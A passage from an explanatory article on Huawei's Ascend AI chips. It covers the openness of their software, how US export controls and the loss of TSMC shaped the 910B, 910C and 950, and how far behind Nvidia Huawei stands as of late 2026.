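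Xu promised that by the end of 2025 Huawei would open the interfaces to CANN's compiler and virtual instruction set and publish the source code of the rest of CANN. Open interfaces would let developers connect their own tools to the compiler without necessarily seeing how it worked. This commitment was narrower than the "full open-source release" described in Xinhua's *Huawei open-sources chip software ecosystem* (2025). It covered the designs of the 910B and 910C but not the original Ascend 910. GMT8 Press reported the opening complete in February 2026.

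Huawei's *Ascend* (2025), a summary of a September 2025 speech to developers, names PyTorch as a main partner but does not mention MindSpore. The other main partners it names are also open-source projects: Triton, for writing chip operations, vLLM, for running language models, and verl, for training them by trial and error.

### What Ascend users choose

Some of Huawei's own researchers work outside MindSpore. In *MindVL*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used MindSpeed, a Huawei library based on Nvidia's Megatron-LM, which runs on PyTorch, to train a model that handles text and images. They wrote that Megatron-LM and other common Nvidia tools could not run directly on Ascend. They also found that CANN was slow at convolutions, a standard operation in image processing, and had to rewrite them as matrix multiplications. Their smaller model still matched a leading Chinese rival after training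 on about a tenth as much data.

*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026), a study from outside Huawei, describes running two large DeepSeek-based models on sixteen chips with vLLM and torch_npu. Yu calls the chips Ascend 910s, but each had 64 GB of memory, twice as much as the 2019 chip, so they were later versions. The software needed twelve patches before it worked properly. One fault corrupted the model's output without causing a crash, and others appeared only when real requests arrived. One service slowed down when it handled more than about four streams of requests at once, and Yu needed a separate program to restart it after chip errors. Both models eventually ran correctly. Yu chose unusually demanding models and tested one version of the software on one machine, so simpler jobs may go more smoothly.

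In *AcOrch*, Chen, Ai and colleagues (2026) studied MindSpore's library for neural networks that learn from graphs, such as maps of who knows whom. On an Ascend 910B, the library spent 83% to 91% of each training step preparing data on the ordinary processor while the AI chip was mostly idle. In one test, the chip's matrix units were busy only 7% of the time. The team's replacement was 2.31 times as fast on average with the same version of MindSpore, so the slowness came mainly from how the library divided the work.

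A handful of papers can't establish market shares, but they are consistent with where Huawei is spending its effort. MindSpore is a working national alternative that would matter a great deal if Chinese developers lost access to foreign frameworks. While PyTorch remains free to use, most have little reason to switch, because the models and tools they want usually appear there first. DeepSeek took another route in December 2026 by publishing DeepInfer, its own software for running models on Ascend (Chu, 2026, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*). MindSpore's developers have adapted by adding a library that helps users import models from Hugging Face, an American site where most models are written for PyTorch.

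## Could Huawei keep making the chip under US restrictions, as Xu said?

Huawei had to stop making the original Ascend 910 because its Taiwanese manufacturer cut off supply in 2020, but it has kept producing Ascend chips. A redesigned version appeared in 2022, and by December 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was using the Ascend 950 to serve customers. For several years Huawei relied heavily on foreign parts, many of them obtained in violation of US restrictions. Its newest chip is also much further behind Nvidia's than the original 910 was.

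A journalist at the launch asked Xu whether the restrictions, which he expected to last, would affect the chip's future. According to Barrett, Xu thought the work would become less efficient and take more effort, but called this "not an insurmountable challenge". On losing design software from Synopsys and Cadence, he said "there will always be alternative companies". Converge Digest reported that Huawei was already working to replace that software.

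The Ascend 910 also contained sixteen general-purpose processor cores compatible with designs from the British company Arm, which develops some of its technology in the United States. Xu said Huawei could use RISC-V, an architecture open to everyone, if Arm's new designs became unavailable. Huawei had not started to switch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Seeks Independence From the US With RISC-V and Ascend Chips*.

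James Lewis of CSIS, a Washington think tank, was more doubtful. He told the South China Morning Post (2019) that Huawei would fairly soon stop depending on American technology for memory and operating systems, but was years behind in many other areas. He was too optimistic about memory, which became one of the hardest parts of an AI chip for Huawei to replace.

### The loss of TSMC

The chip's greatest weakness was its manufacture. TSMC made the main die, the silicon that does the computing, on a 7-nanometre process that used extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Chipmakers use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. EUV's shorter wavelength can print finer lines, so EUV machines print in one exposure what older machines need several precisely aligned exposures to do. The extra exposures slow production, raise its cost and create more chances for defects. Export controls have kept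 EUV machines out of China, so no Chinese factory could simply take over production of Huawei's design.

TSMC could keep making Huawei's chips at first, because the Entity List covered foreign products only if they had enough American content. In May 2020, the Commerce Department extended the Foreign Direct Product Rule to Huawei. A foreign factory then needed a US licence to make Huawei's chips with American equipment or software, even if the chips had no American parts. TSMC used such equipment and stopped shipping to Huawei that September.

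CSET dates both the listing and the tightened rule to 2020, but Huawei had been on the list since May 2019, so TSMC could supply the company for more than a year after the listing. Xu may well have been right when he said in August 2019 that the listing had not affected the chip, since the tightened rule, which did affect it, came nine months later.

TechInsights, apparently writing in about 2022, reported that Huawei could no longer supply systems with the Ascend 910, although customers could still rent it through Huawei's cloud. The sanctions had also blocked a move to a 5-nanometre process. TechInsights concluded that Huawei could not achieve its AI ambitions until it resolved the sanctions. Huawei never resolved them, but its next chip was already close to ready.

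### The 910B

The Ascend 910B first appeared in technical documents in October 2022, and CSET thinks Huawei probably did not market it to outside customers until early 2023. It believed that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, produced the chip on a 7-nanometre process. CSET put the fastest version of the original 910 at 320 TFLOPS and the fastest 910B at 400, both at FP16. Xu had announced 256 TFLOPS for the original, but Huawei made five versions of it. With 32 cores, the fastest would have needed a clock speed of about 1.2 GHz to reach 320 TFLOPS, compared with 1.0 GHz for the chip at the launch.

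CSET attributes half of the 80 TFLOPS gain to a faster clock and a quarter to a second vector unit in each core. The remaining quarter came from a change in how Huawei counted operations. It counted only the matrix units' operations for the original chip, but included the vector units' operations for the 910B. By the newer method, the original chip would have reached 340 TFLOPS, so the real gain was 60 TFLOPS.

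CSET's formula suggests that clock speed mattered even more. It gives each 910B core 8,704 operations per cycle, with 8,192 from the matrix unit and 256 from each of the two vector units. The vector units would then supply about 24 of the 400 TFLOPS, rather than the 40 listed in CSET's breakdown. The formula also explains why other specifications list the 910B at 295 TFLOPS. A version with 20 cores at 1.8 GHz reaches 313 TFLOPS, of which the matrix units supply 295.

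Huawei needed the faster clock because the new chip had fewer working cores, 20 to 25 instead of 30 to 32. CSET suggests that SMIC may have produced so many defects that Huawei had to sell chips with faulty cores switched off, or that Huawei may have designed a smaller die to get more chips from SMIC's limited capacity. CSET estimates that removing six cores from the original die would raise the number of dies that fit on a wafer from 120 to 131. Huawei also enlarged the cores' shared buffer from 32 MB to 192 MB, which would have used some of the space saved by removing cores.

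The 910B first appeared at least two years after the 2020 rule, and CSET puts its performance at only 1.2 times that of the original 910. According to TechRadar, Huawei claimed that the 910B achieved 80% of the efficiency of Nvidia's A100 in training large language models and beat it by 20% in some other tests. The 910B was a usable replacement for the A100, which dated from 2020, but by then Nvidia was already selling the H100, which raised performance from 312 to 989.5 TFLOPS.

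### Who made the newer chips?

In late 2024, evidence emerged that TSMC had made many of the newer Ascend dies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, Huawei had ordered them through shell companies. TSMC stopped supplying those companies after TSMC and TechInsights discovered the scheme. The estimate of up to two million dies comes from CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, puts the number above 2.9 million.

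Either number is large compared with Huawei's output. SemiAnalysis counts 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were the newer 910C. A 910B uses one die and a 910C uses two, so Huawei needed at most about 760,000 dies in 2024 and about 1.5 million in 2025. SMIC made some of them, but 2.9 million dies from TSMC would have been enough for every chip in both years.

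CSET's researchers could not have taken this into account, because their study was out by August 2024, when the Wall Street Journal cited it, according to CSET's *Huawei Readies New Chip to Challenge Nvidia, Surmounting U.S. Sanctions* (2024). Their comparison of the two designs does not depend on who made the dies, and SMIC's difficulties remain a plausible reason for the missing cores. But they called the 910B "a true Chinese-made alternative" to the A100, and the 910B's sales are much weaker evidence of Chinese manufacturing than they seemed. The two-year estimate of the delay is also too short if it means the time until Huawei could produce such chips in China in large numbers.

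Huawei's AI chips depended just as much on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. A 2026 study of Huawei's chip roadmap by the research group Epoch AI cites a teardown of the 910C that found dies from TSMC and HBM from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese firms had bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the United States restricted its sale in December 2024. Epoch AI expected that stock to run out during 2026.

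### The 910C and Xu's roadmap

The 910C combines two large dies in one package. CSET suspected manufacturing trouble after Huawei cut its planned core count from 50 to 24, but the chip did reach customers. In his September 2025 speech, Xu said a system of 384 of them delivered up to 300 petaflops. That is about 780 TFLOPS per chip, three times the peak of the original Ascend 910 and 79% of an H100's. DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C performed 60% as well as an H100, according to the CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank.

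Huawei calls the 384-chip system a SuperPoD. Its fast links let the chips work together much like a single computer, so Huawei can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Xu said Huawei does this because "we don't have access to advanced process nodes", meaning the newest manufacturing processes. He expected mainland China to lag in chip manufacturing for a relatively long time. Large systems use more power, need more cabling and are harder to program, and data can be delayed between distant chips.

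Xu also published a schedule for the next three years, in which computing power would double with each generation. The speeds below are for FP8, a number format that uses half as many bits as FP16.

| Chip | Xu's date (September 2025) | FP8 peak (petaflops) | Later developments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 1 | In mass production in early 2026 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 | – |
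| Ascend 960 | Late 2027 | 2 | 960DT moved to early 2027, 960PR to the third quarter |
| Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | 4 | Still due in 2028 |

David Wang, then Huawei's rotating chairman, announced the new dates for the 960 chips in September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). 董's *华为全联接大会* (2026) adds that an Ascend 980 is due in 2029. The headline of Shilov's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (2026) puts the 960PR's four-bit speed at twice what was expected.

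The design of the 950 reflects what Chinese factories can make. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei shrank each of the two dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres. A smaller die is less likely to contain a defect, and Huawei now depends much more on SMIC. Huawei also made two versions of the chip to save scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM). When a language model answers a question, it first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes the answer piece by piece, which requires constantly reading from memory. The 950PR handles the first stage with cheaper, slower memory, and has half the 910C's memory bandwidth. The 950DT has faster memory for writing answers and for training.

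### Huawei's position in late 2026

DeepSeek's use of the Ascend 950 is the best evidence that Huawei has a working successor to the Ascend 910. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, it warned that it could serve only limited traffic until Huawei's new chips arrived later in the year, the South China Morning Post reported. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek expected the new supply to let it cut prices. By December, the Ascend 950 was handling substantial traffic for a newer model, V4.1 Flash, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

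DeepSeek published figures for two hours of this service. Requests averaged about 98,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The typical answer began after 277 milliseconds and continued at about 138 tokens per second. But DeepSeek had already processed and stored most of the input text, so the short wait is a poor measure of how fast the chips handle a new prompt. The same software supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

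Training is harder to move to Ascend than running finished models. Epoch AI says that DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its planned R2 model on Huawei's chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. The South China Morning Post reported in April 2026 that the leading Chinese models still relied on American chips for training. Xu launched the original 910 as a training chip, so Huawei's success in running finished models meets only part of his aim.

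Huawei remains far behind US companies in the scale of its largest data centres. Epoch AI's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, with the computing power of 81,000 H100s. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the site's computers could use, then worked out which chips Huawei could have installed. Their range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but the central estimate is only 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, after Huawei adds a building with 950s.

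The number of SuperPoDs is less certain. Xu counted more than 300 with the 910C in September 2025. A year later, TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reported more than 1,000 of these, but 董 wrote that the 1,000 used the 950. TechNode's version is more plausible. A thousand 910C systems would need about 384,000 chips, well within Huawei's sales. The 950 system Huawei showed in July had 1,024 chips, so a thousand would need more than a million, about as many 950s as Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in all of 2026.

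Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output for the whole year at 1.5 million Ascend chips, compared with 5.9 million chips from Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Huawei's output provides less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. About 990,000 of Huawei's chips could use Chinese memory, mostly the slower kind in the 950PR. Huawei therefore depends less on foreign parts than it did in 2025, though the slower memory reduces performance somewhat.

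US officials have also tried to limit the market for these chips. In May 2025, the Commerce Department warned that using Ascend chips anywhere without authorisation would violate export controls, according to Jon Peddie Research. Supply may now limit exports more than US restrictions do. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei had put off selling the chips abroad because it could not meet demand in China.

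### Was Xu right?

Xu predicted that Huawei would keep going, but with more work and less efficiency, and it did. TechInsights was right that Huawei could not replace TSMC's best processes, but wrong to conclude that its AI business could not recover without them. Xu was less accurate about the schedule. He had said the restrictions would not delay the Ascend 920, but his 2025 roadmap went straight from the 910C to the 950.

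Huawei's chips have fallen further behind Nvidia's under the restrictions. The original Ascend 910 had 82% of the peak performance of the A100, which came out the following year. The Ascend 950 has about 15% of the peak performance of Nvidia's B300 in the four-bit format that both support, and about half the peak performance of the four-year-old H100 at FP8. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030. TSMC's process for Nvidia's next chips fits about twice as many transistors into each square millimetre as SMIC's best process in mass production.

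Some of the gap would probably exist even without the controls, since Nvidia had better software and a long head start. But with access to TSMC, Huawei could have used much the same manufacturing processes as Nvidia and would not have spent two years redesigning a chip it already had. The smuggling made the controls less effective than they would have been with stricter enforcement.

The controls also helped Huawei by restricting sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, which left Chinese companies with fewer alternatives. Caixin Global (2025) credits those restrictions with making Ascend more popular in China. In 2019 Xu had to persuade customers to try an unfamiliar chip when they could still buy Nvidia's, but by 2026 Huawei had more Chinese customers than it could supply.
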